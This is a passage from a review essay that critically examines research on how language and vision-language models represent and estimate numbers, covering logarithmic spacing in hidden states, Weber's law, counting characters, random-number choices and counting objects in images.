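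This reinterpretation assumes that the main axis is logarithmic. Cacioli estimated compression from distances in all directions, not along that axis. AlQuabeh and colleagues found nearly logarithmic spacing along the main axis in Mistral-7B, but in LLaMA-3.1-8B the numbers were poorly ordered along it. If the axis had a compression exponent of 0.2, the spread in number units would grow as n^0.61 instead of n^0.81.

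Even the slight decline in scatter is less certain than it appears. The exponent was negative in all 48 combinations of model and layer, which Cacioli calculates would happen by chance less than once in 10^14 tries. That calculation treats the 48 results as independent, but each layer passes most of its hidden state on to the next, two of the three models share their initial training, and all three read the same five sentences. Each standard deviation is also estimated from only five values, which typically makes it wrong by about a third.

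### Where a model's randomness comes from

Scatter between sentences is only a proxy for random noise. It may even be useful to the model, since a 7 could be an age, a score or a day of the month, and its representation may need to reflect which one it is. The scatter was larger for common numbers, which Cacioli attributes to the wider range of contexts in which they appear. Small numbers are also the most common, so this explanation is hard to separate from an effect of magnitude.

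Scatter doesn't necessarily cause mistakes, either. When a model compares two numbers in one sentence, the wording may shift its representations of both in the same direction and leave their order unchanged.

Sampling is one source of randomness in a language model's output. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how often unlikely tokens are drawn. If a model gives one of two answers a probability of 99%, doubling the temperature from its normal value of 1 lowers this only to about 91%. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a model's ratings of sentences stayed highly stable at temperatures from 0 to 2 because it put nearly all its probability on one response. Sampling can therefore produce errors that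 follow Weber's law only if the model's probabilities already depend on the ratio between the numbers.

A model can also produce a human-looking error curve without any randomness. Suppose it always answers wrongly when comparing 47 with 49 and always answers correctly when comparing 53 with 55. Its accuracy, averaged over many pairs, could still rise smoothly with the ratio between the numbers. Repeating the same question, rewording it and changing the numbers would show how much of the variation comes from randomness, the wording and the particular numbers.

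### A measure of precision that leaves out noise

In the study of spacing, Cacioli also tested whether models represent small numbers more precisely than large ones. Cacioli measured precision as 1 divided by the distance between the hidden states for neighbouring test numbers, and predicted that it would fall as numbers grew. It fell in 31 of Llama's 33 sets of hidden states (one before the first layer and one after each of the 32 layers) and in none of Qwen's 29. Mistral did not pass the test for numbers. Cacioli counts the prediction as unsupported overall.

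These failures are not evidence against a logarithmic scale, because the measure does not reflect precision in the usual sense. It ignores scatter, and it *rises* when numbers move closer together, even though that should make them harder to distinguish. The test numbers were also unevenly spaced, with steps such as 9 to 10, 10 to 15 and 500 to 700. Even on a perfectly logarithmic scale, the measure would have almost no overall trend across them (a rank correlation of about −0.1).

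When Cacioli adjusted for the size of each step on a logarithmic scale, the measure was almost flat in every model. Logarithmic spacing predicts this, but the result provides no separate evidence about noise.

### Changing a number's position on the scale

Cacioli's test of whether models use their number scale worked as follows:

1. Train a probe to predict the logarithm of a number from its hidden state. The probe's weights define a *magnitude direction*.
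2. Ask the model to compare two quantities, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", and record the probability of each answer.
3. Ask again, but add a step along the magnitude direction to the hidden state at one layer, leaving the rest of the hidden state unchanged.
4. Repeat with steps in ten random directions, since any large disturbance could affect the answer.

The planned test used numerals, but the two models got 97.6% and 99.4% of the comparisons right. That left little room for a change to show, and the test failed. Cacioli then ran an unplanned version with quantities written in words, on which the models scored 79% and 74%. The table compares an early layer of each model with the layer where logarithmic spacing was clearest.

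| Model and layer | Average change in answer probability | Size relative to random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 5 | 2.8 percentage points | 4.07 times |
| Llama, layer 23 | 0.1 percentage points | 1.22 times |
| Mistral, layer 13 | 1.1 percentage points | 2.85 times |
| Mistral, layer 22 | 0.1 percentage points | 2.29 times |

Larger steps had larger effects in the early layers but not in the late ones. Cacioli suggests that early layers hold magnitude in a form the model uses for comparison, while late layers arrange it to help predict the following text. In Mistral, though, the magnitude direction was nearly as distinct from random directions in the late layer as in the early one.

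For Llama's layer 23, the paper's table gives a change in probability of 0.001, but its text gives 0.011, compared with 0.009 for random directions. Both values fit a ratio of 1.22, so one of them probably has a misplaced decimal point. The table's value seems more likely, because Mistral's late layer also had a change of 0.001. In that case, hardly any direction affected the answer, and the experiment reveals little about what the layer does. If the change was instead 0.011, random changes affected the answer more than they did in layer 5, but changing the magnitude direction had little more effect than random changes. That would be better evidence that the model doesn't use this direction for comparison.

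The steps in the late layers may have been too small. In the study of jumps at 10 and 100, Cacioli multiplied each step by the size of the probe's weights. When numbers lie further apart in a hidden state, a probe needs smaller weights to read them, so this rule shortens the step where a longer one is needed to move a number the same distance along the scale. The experiment on magnitude may have used the same rule. In the jump study, the direction separating one-digit from two-digit numbers also had less effect in Llama's late layers, but the effect was still 12 to 34 times that of random directions.

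Even four times the effect of a random direction is modest. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one. If Llama used only one direction, the probe found it exactly, and the effect was proportional to the step, the magnitude direction should have about 80 times the average effect of a random one. Probably either the probe found the relevant direction imperfectly or many other directions also affect the answer.

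### A readable direction and a used direction

Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, show that an accurate probe can miss the direction a network uses to compare numbers. They trained a small network to name the largest number so far at each point in sequences drawn evenly from 1 to 1,000. A probe explained 98% of the variation in the numbers' values, but its direction was about 78° away from the main axis, which the network used for comparison.

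The researchers then copied parts of a larger number's representation into a smaller number's. When they copied only the position on the main axis, the network treated the smaller number as larger at 40% of the relevant places in the sequence, but almost never named the larger number. When they copied everything except that position, the named number changed 92% of the time and the comparison changed less than 3% of the time. A compressed axis could therefore affect how a model compares numbers without limiting how exactly it can name them.

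This network also departed from Weber's law. It selected the right number less sharply among small numbers that were close together than among large ones. Small numbers were as common as large ones in the sequences, but they were seldom the largest so far, so training required the network to select them less often. Precision for a number may depend more on how often the task requires selecting it than on how often it appears.

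Larger models also seem to use more than one component of a number's representation. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) replaced a component that carries a number's identity but doesn't affect the digit the model is about to write. The later digits then followed the inserted number, while random displacements had little such effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the number stored there, but not that it stores the number on a logarithmic scale.

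### When the comparison happens

Changes to late layers may also fail because the model has already compared the numbers. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Qwen2.5-7B chooses the larger of two numbers. They copied parts of the hidden states from one question into another and checked whether the answer changed. By layer 13, the model holds the first number's value along a single direction. In layer 14, it copies this value to the position of the second number, and 12 neurons in layers 14 and 15 do much of the comparison. The rest of the model's 28 layers mainly need the result of that comparison.

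In one example of this last step, the researchers copied the relevant hidden state from a question about 60 and 10 into one about 3 and 10, and the model answered 3. The copied state carried the information that the *first* number was larger, not the value 60.

Llama may follow a similar timetable. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) tested the same version of Llama as Cacioli, with questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?". The model's hidden states already separated true comparisons from false ones by layer 13. Cacioli's late change came ten layers after that, when the number's position on the scale might no longer matter. The timing may differ between the two studies, because quantities in words could take longer to process than numerals. A fairer test would move the number by a fixed ratio at each layer up to the comparison.

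Neither of these studies shows that models compare numbers on a logarithmic scale. Hindupur and colleagues used pairs of two-digit numbers with different first digits, and Qwen receives each digit as a separate token, so the direction they found could mostly represent the first digit. Bhardia and colleagues also found that the position of the first digit mattered in every model they tested. The experiments show that changing a direction is enough to change the answer, but they don't show that the direction is necessary, because the model could still compute the answer another way without it.

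### Counting characters to break a line

The best evidence that a language model uses a graded count comes from the study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To predict a line break, the model must estimate how full the current line is, compare that with the length of earlier lines, and decide whether the next word fits. In one test, the line had 42 characters out of 50 and the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. The model correctly predicted a line break.

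Gurnee and colleagues found ten count features with overlapping ranges. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and for most counts two features are active at once. The average hidden states for the counts form a curved path, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation between them. Probes trained to identify the exact count had a typical error of five characters, so the model's count is approximate at this stage. It becomes more precise over the next few layers.

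Gurnee and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether the model uses this path. In the first, they erased the dimensions that contain it. Compared with erasing the same number of random dimensions, this greatly worsened the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. In the second, they replaced the representation of the count in the "aluminum" example with average representations of other counts. The model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly, even when they altered only the six main dimensions. This is a stronger test than adding a step along a probe's direction, because each replacement represents a specific count that the model normally encounters.

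The model then compares the count with the line's width. Some of its *attention heads*, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens, rotate the path so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads respond most strongly when a certain number of characters remain, and that number differs between heads. A fixed rotation can detect the same number of remaining characters at every width only if the counts are spaced fairly evenly along the path. On a logarithmic scale, it would instead detect a fixed ratio, such as a line that is 90% full, which would leave 5 characters on a line of 50 and 15 on a line of 150.

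Some of the model's counting errors do not depend on ratio. In code, the characters "@@" can mark a place where counting should restart. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted them into ordinary text without changing the line's length, some attention heads attended to them as if they marked a new line, and the model stopped predicting the line break correctly. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only moderate effects. The most disruptive pairs were mostly related to code, so the mistakes reflect what the model has learned about text.

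### How far the count features resemble number neurons

Gurnee and colleagues compare the widening of the count features with that of number neurons. They found similar widths in features extracted with three dictionaries of different sizes, so the widening is unlikely to be an artifact of one analysis.

But in monkeys, the range of numbers that a number neuron responds to widens roughly in *proportion* to its preferred number, and Gurnee and colleagues did not report whether the features' ranges do the same. The two ranges above are both about 20 characters wide, whereas proportional widening would make the second about 24 wide, but their limits are too approximate to settle the matter. The researchers also found that regular waves, which do not allow for widening, described the path almost as well as the best possible set of dimensions, losing at most 10% of the variance. This suggests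 that the widening is moderate.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of the study on open-weight models, using lines of 150 characters. In the stronger models, the average hidden states again formed a smooth curve, and Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B had features that peaked at particular counts. In Llama and Qwen3-8B, the angle around the curve increased almost evenly with the count. A straight line explained 98% of the variation, whereas it would explain only about 80% if the angle followed a logarithmic scale and 96% if it followed a square-root scale. The angle therefore looks evenly spaced or mildly compressed. T-Tech did not change the hidden states, so the replication supports the finding about the curve's shape but does not show that the models use it.

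The widening could come from how the model counts. Haiku estimates a line's length from the number of tokens and their average length, about four characters, then corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Small errors would accumulate along the line. If they were independent, the spread of the estimates would grow as √n, as it does when people count aloud, and the features for larger counts would need to cover wider ranges even on an evenly spaced scale. Measuring the probe's error separately at 20, 40, 80 and 160 characters, on lines long enough to include all four, would help distinguish accumulated counting error from Weber's law. Between 20 and 80 characters, the error should double if it grows as √n, and quadruple if it grows in proportion to the count, as Weber's law predicts.

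## Comparing and estimating quantities in text

Researchers can test a language model's answers much as they test a person's, without knowing what happens inside the model. But models make very few mistakes on the questions psychologists usually ask. The models that Yuchi and colleagues tested always chose the larger number when both numbers were in the same notation. Researchers cannot measure a Weber fraction for a model that makes no errors, so they have had to find a substitute for errors or ask harder questions.

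### Early substitutes for reaction time

In *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023) used the similarity between hidden states in place of reaction time, as Wang and Varma later did for a vision network. They tested the numbers 1 to 9, as digits and as words, in six small models, including BERT and GPT-2. The expected curves explained 95% of the variation in average similarity for the distance effect, 79% for the ratio effect and 65% for the size effect. The size effect was strong only for digits, where the curve explained 84% of the variation.

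Even that last figure is poor evidence of compression, because Shah and colleagues averaged the similarity of all pairs with the same smaller number. Pairs whose smaller number is 1 have gaps of one to eight, but the only pair whose smaller number is 8 is 8 and 9. The average gap therefore shrinks as the smaller number grows, and average similarity rises even if the numbers are evenly spaced. If similarity falls in proportion to distance, a straight line would explain 100% of the variation in these averages for an evenly spaced scale and 88% for a logarithmic one.

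The ratio effect has a similar weakness. Shultz, Nobandegani and Wang (2022), in *A Neural Model of Number Comparison with Surprisingly Robust Generalization*, trained a network with only six adjustable weights to compare the numbers 1 to 9. The network received the numbers as plain, uncompressed values, but it still made larger errors when the ratio between them was closer to one. As in the tests of vision networks, gap and ratio are too closely correlated among these numbers (−0.84) for a ratio effect to be strong evidence of compression.

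Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, measured GPT-3's confidence instead, defined as the probability of the correct answer divided by the total probability of "yes" and "no". When they asked it to compare two numbers directly, GPT-3 was too certain for any effect to show. They then asked less directly, telling it the values of x and y and asking whether x was less than y. With this wording, GPT-3 was more confident when the numbers were further apart.

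This result resembles human behaviour only in part. Adding the word "hundred" to both numbers made GPT-3 more confident, but under Weber's law, comparing 100 with 200 should be exactly as hard as comparing 1 with 2. GPT-3 also showed a reversed distance effect for months of the year. It was more certain about the order of consecutive months than of distant ones, perhaps because text often lists consecutive months together.

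Some newer models also show a reversed distance effect. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) reports that 15 of 22 language models were less accurate on items six places apart than on neighbours when they had to rely on information in the prompt. The researchers could estimate how much written reasoning 17 models needed, and 15 of those needed more for the items that were further apart. A model would behave this way if it worked out the order by linking neighbours one at a time, because distant items need more links. If it instead read both items off a magnitude scale, distant items should be easier.

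### "Three dozen" against "twenty-eight"

Cacioli asked models to compare quantities in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", so that they would make real errors. The 1,500 pairs covered six ratios from 1.05 to 3.00. The software always took the model's most likely answer, so none of the errors came from random sampling.

Llama-3-8B was right 78.5% of the time, Mistral-7B 74.8% and Qwen-2.5-7B 83.9%. Cacioli estimated Weber fractions of 0.20 for Llama, 0.53 for Mistral and 0.18 for Qwen. The values for Llama and Qwen are close to those of educated adults. The ratio between the numbers predicted these two models' answers better than the difference did, while the difference was the better predictor for Mistral.

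The estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.36 for Llama and from 0.04 to 1.53 for Qwen. When comparing 10 with 12, an observer at the lower end of Qwen's interval would be almost perfect, and one at the upper end would be right 53% of the time.

More seriously, a Weber fraction of 0.20 does not describe Llama's answers. The logarithmic formula gives the score that an observer with that fraction should reach at each ratio. It can also be solved for the Weber fraction that each of Llama's scores would require.

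| Ratio | Observer with w = 0.20 | Llama's score | w needed for Llama's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 57% | 75.2% | 0.05 |
| 3.00 | over 99.9% | 89.2% | 0.63 |

Llama did much better than this observer on the closest pairs and much worse on the easiest ones. A person with a Weber fraction of 0.20 would hardly ever choose the smaller of two quantities when one is three times the other, but Llama did so about once in nine tries. With 250 pairs at each ratio, the sampling error is about three percentage points, far too small to explain either gap. The Weber fraction needed to match Llama's accuracy at a ratio of 3.00 is about 12 times the one needed at 1.05, but Weber's law requires a single value. Llama's behaviour is therefore Weber-like only in that accuracy rises with ratio.

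Occasional guessing could explain the errors on easy pairs, but it would also lower the score on close ones. Llama may instead have handled different questions in different ways. For example, it would get both scores in the table if it converted the quantities exactly on 46% of questions, guessed on 22%, and compared them with a Weber fraction of 0.20 on the other 32%. Many other mixtures would fit the two scores equally well. To test this explanation, researchers would have to check whether the errors cluster on particular expressions, such as those with "dozen", regardless of ratio.

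Qwen was far more confident than Llama in its individual answers, but its accuracy depended on ratio at least as clearly. Cacioli concludes that the ratio effect doesn't require approximate processing, which fits the earlier point that an error curve can look human without any randomness.

### When the question format gets in the way

Mistral scored only 50.0% in a control test with ordinary digits because it favoured one answer position regardless of the numbers. The prompt format may have caused this, since Mistral got 99.4% of digit comparisons right in Cacioli's intervention experiment. The format Cacioli had originally planned also produced scores of 50% until the options were explicitly labelled A and B. Cacioli instead interprets Mistral's score as a sign that its number scale isn't connected to its answers, and rules out the format because the other models received the same one, but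 a prompt that suits one model may not suit another.

Llama and Mistral both performed at chance on durations and distances, scoring between 47% and 50%, although their hidden states for these quantities also had compressed spacing. The questions mixed units, so a model comparing "1 year" with "200 days" had to convert one into the other first. Cacioli acknowledges that the failure may lie in this conversion, which makes the result weak evidence that comparison requires more than a compressed scale. A single-unit test would have settled this, but Cacioli skipped it because the models were already performing at chance. That reasoning assumes the mixed units weren't the cause.

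Yuchi and colleagues found a similar dependence on format when they asked language models questions such as which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580. The seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 50% and 70%. The two worst, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, almost always chose the second number. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that these models were copying the position of the correct answer from the example question in the prompt. When the researchers swapped the numbers in that example, Llama-2 always chose the first number instead.

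GPT-4.1, a larger model from 2025, scored 94%. Its accuracy fell to between 75% and 85% when the numbers were within about 7% of each other, which looks like a ratio effect. But it also made errors at every ratio. An estimator that scored 80% on pairs 7% apart would make almost no errors once one number was 50% larger than the other, so part of GPT-4.1's error, like Llama's, seems unrelated to how close the quantities are.

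Across the models, the accuracy of written answers also generally fell as the numbers grew larger or longer, which Weber's law does not predict when the ratio between the numbers stays the same. Ordinary training on such comparisons removed most of the mistakes, raising the smaller models' average accuracy from 57% to 92%. The low scores therefore reflect a lack of training on the task at least as much as any limit on precision.

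### Estimating lengths, distances and durations

Estimation tasks avoid the problem of perfect scores, because the answer can be slightly wrong. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, gave nine models four such tasks:

- locating a marker on a line
- judging the ratio of two lines' lengths
- judging the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path
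- judging how long a conversation lasted from its transcript

Ma and colleagues presented the first three tasks as text, images or both, and drew the lines in the text version with keyboard characters. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama-4 Maverick. Each model had access to its previous questions and answers, much as a person remembers recent trials. The researchers turned off written reasoning wherever they could.

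As in the number-line experiments, people's estimates in such tasks drift towards what they have recently seen, especially when the current value is hard to perceive. Ma and colleagues describe this with a weighted average:

estimate = (1 − k) × current value + k × average of earlier values.

If the average is 0.5 and k is 0.2, a marker at 0.9 gets an estimate of 0.82 and one at 0.1 gets 0.18. Llama-4 Maverick's estimates of line ratios showed this pull toward the average. Across the models, evidence for the pull was stronger with images than with text, and more accurate models generally showed more of it.

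The pull is human-like, but it isn't evidence of a compressed scale, because the estimates still lie on a straight line when k is the same at every size. Ma and colleagues also fitted observer models with a logarithmic scale, but they don't report whether the spread of estimates grew with the quantity. Two of the tasks are also poorly suited to testing this, because their answers can't exceed 1, which narrows the spread near that limit.

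Ma and colleagues recognise that a fixed tendency to give moderate answers would produce the same pull, so they checked whether k rose when it should, for example when they blurred the images or showed the model more earlier trials. A model gained a point for each of 15 checks in which k rose or stayed the same, and lost a point for each in which it fell. GPT-5 Mini scored about 12, Llama-4 Maverick about 11, and the other seven models between 1 and 7. Random changes in k would typically produce scores between about -4 and 4, so the evidence is convincing for only two of the nine models.

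An accurate model did not always combine sources of information well. On the path task, GPT-5 Mini's typical error, as a share of the error from always guessing the average, was 1% with a text description and 20% with an image. People given two sources weight each by its reliability, in proportion to 1 divided by its variance. With errors in a ratio of 1 to 20, that rule gives the image about 0.25% of the weight. GPT-5 Mini gave it much more, so adding the image moved its answers away from the almost perfect estimate it made from text. Llama-4 Maverick did better with text and images together than the best possible weighted average of the two.

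### Counting the items in a list

Text can also present a set of items to count, which is closer to numerosity than comparing numerals is. For counting without written reasoning, *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) assumes that the language model's internal count has noise proportional to the number of items, as in scalar variability. For counting with written reasoning, it assumes that the language model goes through the items one by one, with a small, independent chance of failing at each step.

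The table compares the two with illustrative values that give the same accuracy for five items.

| Items | Estimate with w = 0.05 | Steps that each fail 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 68% | 90% |
| 20 | 38% | 82% |
| 40 | 20% | 67% |
| 100 | 8% | 37% |

Accuracy falls with list length in both cases, so a decline alone is not evidence of an approximate number system. The shape of the decline and the wrong answers are more informative. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) describes errors that fall on round numbers, whereas noise on a smooth scale would spread errors across all the numbers near the correct one.

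*Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) reports that models' accuracy at counting also depends on the kind of item, even when the wording of the question and the make-up of the list stay the same. Weber's law does not account for such differences, because it predicts accuracy only from the number of items.

### Picking a random number

Asking a model for a random number might indirectly reveal a compressed scale. If the model chose evenly along a logarithmic scale from 1 to 30, it would pick 1 about nine times as often as the average number between 2 and 29. People who generate random sequences favour small numbers, according to *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026).

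Ansari calculated the exact probability of each answer in models with up to 8 billion parameters. Before instruction training, the models picked 1 about a third as often as they picked each number between 2 and 29, on average. They avoided 30 just as strongly, and many models otherwise chose almost evenly. The probabilities show no trace of a logarithmic scale or of the high frequency of small numbers in text.

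Instruction training made the choices much less evenly spread in all 15 pairs of models that Ansari compared. One version of Gemma picked 17 almost every time. The trained models also almost never chose multiples of ten, although round numbers are common in text. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that one model chose 42 in 78% of requests for a number from 1 to 100. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of cases. The models seem to habitually favor numbers that look random. People do this too. In surveys that Ansari cites, 28% of respondents chose 7 when asked for a number from 0 to 9.

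### How written reasoning and tools change the errors

Weber errors appear when an observer has only an approximate sense of a quantity and must answer directly from it. Written reasoning lets a model avoid them. Asked to compare "three dozen" with "twenty-eight", a model can write 3 × 12 = 36 and then compare 36 with 28 digit by digit. The written 36 is an exact symbol that the model can reread in later steps, so it can't blur into 35 or 37 as a position on a noisy scale might. To count a list, the model can number the items as it goes. If it has a tool for running code, it can pass the list to a short program, which counts 1,000 items as exactly as 10.

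The model can still make mistakes, but for different reasons. It may skip an item, misread a unit or write a faulty program, and the risk then depends on how many steps there are and how hard they are. People's errors change in a similar way when they count aloud.

GPT-5 Mini probably calculated its answers in the text version of the path task instead of estimating them. Its score on that version was nearly perfect, and Ma and colleagues attribute this to its reasoning, which they could reduce but not switch off. The model can calculate from a text description of a path but has to estimate from an image.

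Telling a model to answer with only a number doesn't always prevent reasoning either. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given this instruction, but in 400 of 460 replies it wrote out its counting until it reached the length limit. Its measured counting limit was 39 to 65 items in that test, and 320 to 424 when longer replies were allowed. An estimator with a Weber fraction of 0.1 would give the exact number for 320 items only about 1% of the time. The limit of 39 to 65 items reflects the permitted reply length and is little evidence of how precisely the model represents number.

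Models also choose more randomly when they follow a procedure. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that strong models can produce fairly random numbers if they use a tool or write out the steps of a random-number algorithm, although writing them out is slow and expensive.

Some quantities can only be estimated from text. For example, a model can estimate how long a conversation lasted by counting the words in its transcript and assuming a speaking rate. Tasks like this, with a wide range of true values and many repeated estimates of each, would be the best way to test whether the spread of estimates grows with the quantity.

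## Counting objects in images

A picture of scattered objects contains no digits or number words, so a vision-language model is in much the same position as a monkey or a person looking at dots. If the model estimates as people do, Weber's law predicts that for sets of more than four, the *relative error* (the average error divided by the true number) will stay constant as sets grow. With a bell-shaped spread of answers, it would be about 0.8 times w, or 12% for an observer with w = 0.15. Overestimates should be as common as underestimates, and the type of object should hardly matter.

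People don't fully match these predictions either, because they tend to underestimate large sets. In the experiments where estimates grew as n^0.83, someone who was right about 20 objects would estimate 100 objects as about 76. So a model that undercounts large sets could still resemble a person.

### Up to ten objects

*Visual enumeration remains challenging for multimodal generative AI* reports how well seven models named the number of objects in a picture and how well five image generators drew a requested number. Newer models have superseded all of them, but the results show what a lack of number sense looks like. For each of five types of object, the naming task used 50 pictures of every number from 1 to 10. The types were apples, people, butterflies, coloured dots and regularly placed clip art.

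Accuracy ranged from 28% for ViLT, a small early model, to 89% for the largest version of Qwen2.5-VL. In the weaker models, errors depended heavily on the type of object. The lowest correlation between two object types, based on the full pattern of right and wrong answers, was 0.04 for ViLT, 0.85 for Qwen and 0.87 for GPT-4V. LLaVA overestimated the number of people and underestimated the number of butterflies, which should not happen if it had a general sense of number.

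The researchers also applied a standard test of children's counting, in which a child "knows" a number after giving it correctly at least 67% of the time and using it for other sets less than half the time. No model was classed above four, and the researchers suggest that current models cannot count at all. That seems too strong for Qwen, because four is the highest level they list. Even if Qwen made no mistakes on sets of one to four, it would have needed 82% accuracy on sets of 5 to 10 to reach its overall score. A system that only estimated would need a w of about 0.05 to do that well, a third of the value the researchers assume for people.

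Their measure of human-likeness, the correlation with an ideal human observer, has a similar problem because it hardly distinguishes counting from estimating. Under the same assumptions about that observer, a model that counted every set perfectly would still score about 0.8. LLaVA scored 0.85 with only 37% of its answers correct, and the four best models scored between 0.89 and 0.93.

Drawing a given number of objects was harder than naming the number shown. The best generator, FLUX, produced the right number 44% of the time, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 never succeeded with nine or ten objects. FLUX and DALL-E 2 sometimes arranged the wrong number of dots in the shape of the requested digit, so they had linked a digit such as "8" to its shape and not to a quantity.

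The training data may be partly responsible for poor counting. The researchers counted the numbers of objects mentioned in captions from two large image collections, Conceptual Captions and LAION-400M. Larger numbers appeared less often, following a power law, although the frequency of multiples of ten fell more slowly. Numbers in ordinary text follow a similar pattern, and efficient coding would predict a compressed scale from it. But the count covers only the numbers people wrote, which may differ from the numbers of objects in the pictures. Captions for photographs of crowds seldom give the number of people, and the researchers also found captions whose numbers had nothing to do with the picture. The rarity of large numbers can't fully explain poor counting, because small networks have developed a number sense from images with similar frequencies.

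### Up to 100 objects

Fu and colleagues extended the range to 100 with NumerosityVLM, a set of 10,800 computer-generated pictures. It has 50 pictures for each combination of 12 numbers, three types of object (apples, butterflies and human figures) and six conditions. In the basic condition, all objects are the same size, so larger sets cover more of the picture. A second condition keeps the total area constant by shrinking the objects as their number grows, and a third packs them into a region of roughly fixed size. The other three successively remove texture, shape and colour, leaving plain grey dots.

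Four of the seven models scored between 71% and 84% overall. The other three scored between 16% and 27% and tended to repeat the same few answers. The table gives averages for the four better models.

| Number of objects | Correct answers | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 95% | 0.02 |
| 5 to 20 | 86% | 0.04 |
| 20 to 100 | 52% | about 0.17 |

Relative error quadrupled between the two larger ranges, whereas Weber's law predicts no change. However, the models had to choose from a list of options. Guessing would succeed 8.34% of the time, or about once in 12 tries, so the options were presumably the 12 numbers in the test: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 11, 18, 29, 46, 74 and 100. If so, the smallest possible mistake for 46 objects is to answer 29, which is 37% too low. Dividing the relative error by the share of wrong answers shows that wrong answers for the larger sets were off by about 35% on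 average, so a typical wrong answer was one option away. The relative error therefore mostly reflects how often the models were wrong, not how far off their estimates would have been without the list.

Accuracy is a fairer test. The larger options are almost evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so an observer who follows Weber's law should do about as well with 46 objects as with 11. If the observer picks the option nearest to a noisy estimate on that scale, matching the models' accuracy would require a Weber fraction (w) of about 0.13 for 5 to 20 objects, which is typical of an educated adult, but about 0.35 for 20 to 100. Precision therefore fell faster than Weber's law predicts, unless a consistent tendency to undercount caused many of the mistakes.

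All seven models undercounted on average above 50, and the better ones began to do so at larger numbers. But the test included only two numbers above 50, 74 and 100, and every possible mistake at 100 is an undercount, so only the result for 74 is informative. A person following the n^0.83 curve would also choose 74 for a set of 100.

The type of object hardly mattered in this test, and results varied much less between conditions than between models. Packing the objects together made no significant difference to accuracy, although density biases people's estimates. The models may still have had this bias, because a shift in an estimate smaller than the gap between two answer options would not change the answer.

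A more direct test of Weber's law is to add a few dots to a set and ask how many are new. Nguyen, Maeda and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating 'Graphical Perception' with Multimodal LLMs*, added up to 10 dots to sets of 10, 100 or 1,000. Weber's law predicts that this becomes much harder as the starting set grows. The models they had trained for the task were off by 3.2, 3.2 and 3.1 dots on average, close to the 3.3 expected from picking a number from 1 to 10 at random. The models had apparently learned almost nothing about the task at any size, so the lack of a Weber effect is not evidence about their number scale.

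### Where the count is lost

Fu and colleagues trained linear probes at every stage of the models, from the first image layer to the last language layer. Early in the image encoder, the probes could read the number from the average over all parts of the image, but not yet from the single list of values that summarises the whole image. By the end of the encoder, they could read it from both, whether the model counted well or poorly. The better and weaker models differed only in the language layers, where the number stayed readable in the better models but became harder to read towards the output in the weaker ones.

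This suggests that models that count poorly detect the objects but fail to map them to the right number word. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines the same question by separating recognition, numerosity and articulation. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) cites that paper as evidence that image features contain the count but the model decodes it incorrectly at the output.

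Fu and colleagues trained their probes on coloured dots of constant size, so the dots' total area increased with their number. A probe could therefore succeed by measuring area instead of number. Training the probes on pictures with constant total area would show whether the early layers encode number itself.

The four better counters are the same models whose language components, as described earlier, space written numbers almost logarithmically. This overlap does not show that a logarithmic scale helps a model count. InternVL3-1B, the worst counter, had a fairly good logarithmic fit, explaining 84% of the variation. Among the four better counters, LLaVA-OneVision had the best fit but was the least accurate. The better counters are also mostly newer and larger, which could improve both their counting and their number lines without one causing the other.

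### Exact counts of up to 150 dots

Jia and colleagues removed the answer options and asked nine models for an exact number. The pictures showed 1 to 60 black dots on a white background. They also tested the two best models on up to 200 dots. The table gives each model's exact-counting range with its 95% interval, and the Weber fraction that an estimator would need to achieve that range. The last column gives accuracy on photographs of 8 to 80 objects.

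| Model | Exact-counting range | w needed | Exact on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3 (3–20) | 0.13 | 22% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 (6–7) | 0.065 | 11% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 (6–15) | 0.065 | 14% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 (6–9) | 0.056 | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 (4–9) | 0.056 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 (3–12) | 0.056 | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 (6–50) | 0.020 | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 (50–200) | 0.0026 | 51% |
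| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 (100–200) | 0.0026 | 52% |

The required Weber fractions (w) come from the exact-naming formula, which predicts that an estimator's accuracy falls to 80% at about 0.39/w items. To match the two best Gemini models, an estimator would need a w of about 0.003, which is at least 40 times smaller than the averages for educated adults and far smaller than any animal's. These models must therefore be counting in some way, at least up to 150 dots. Every model mostly undercounted beyond its range.

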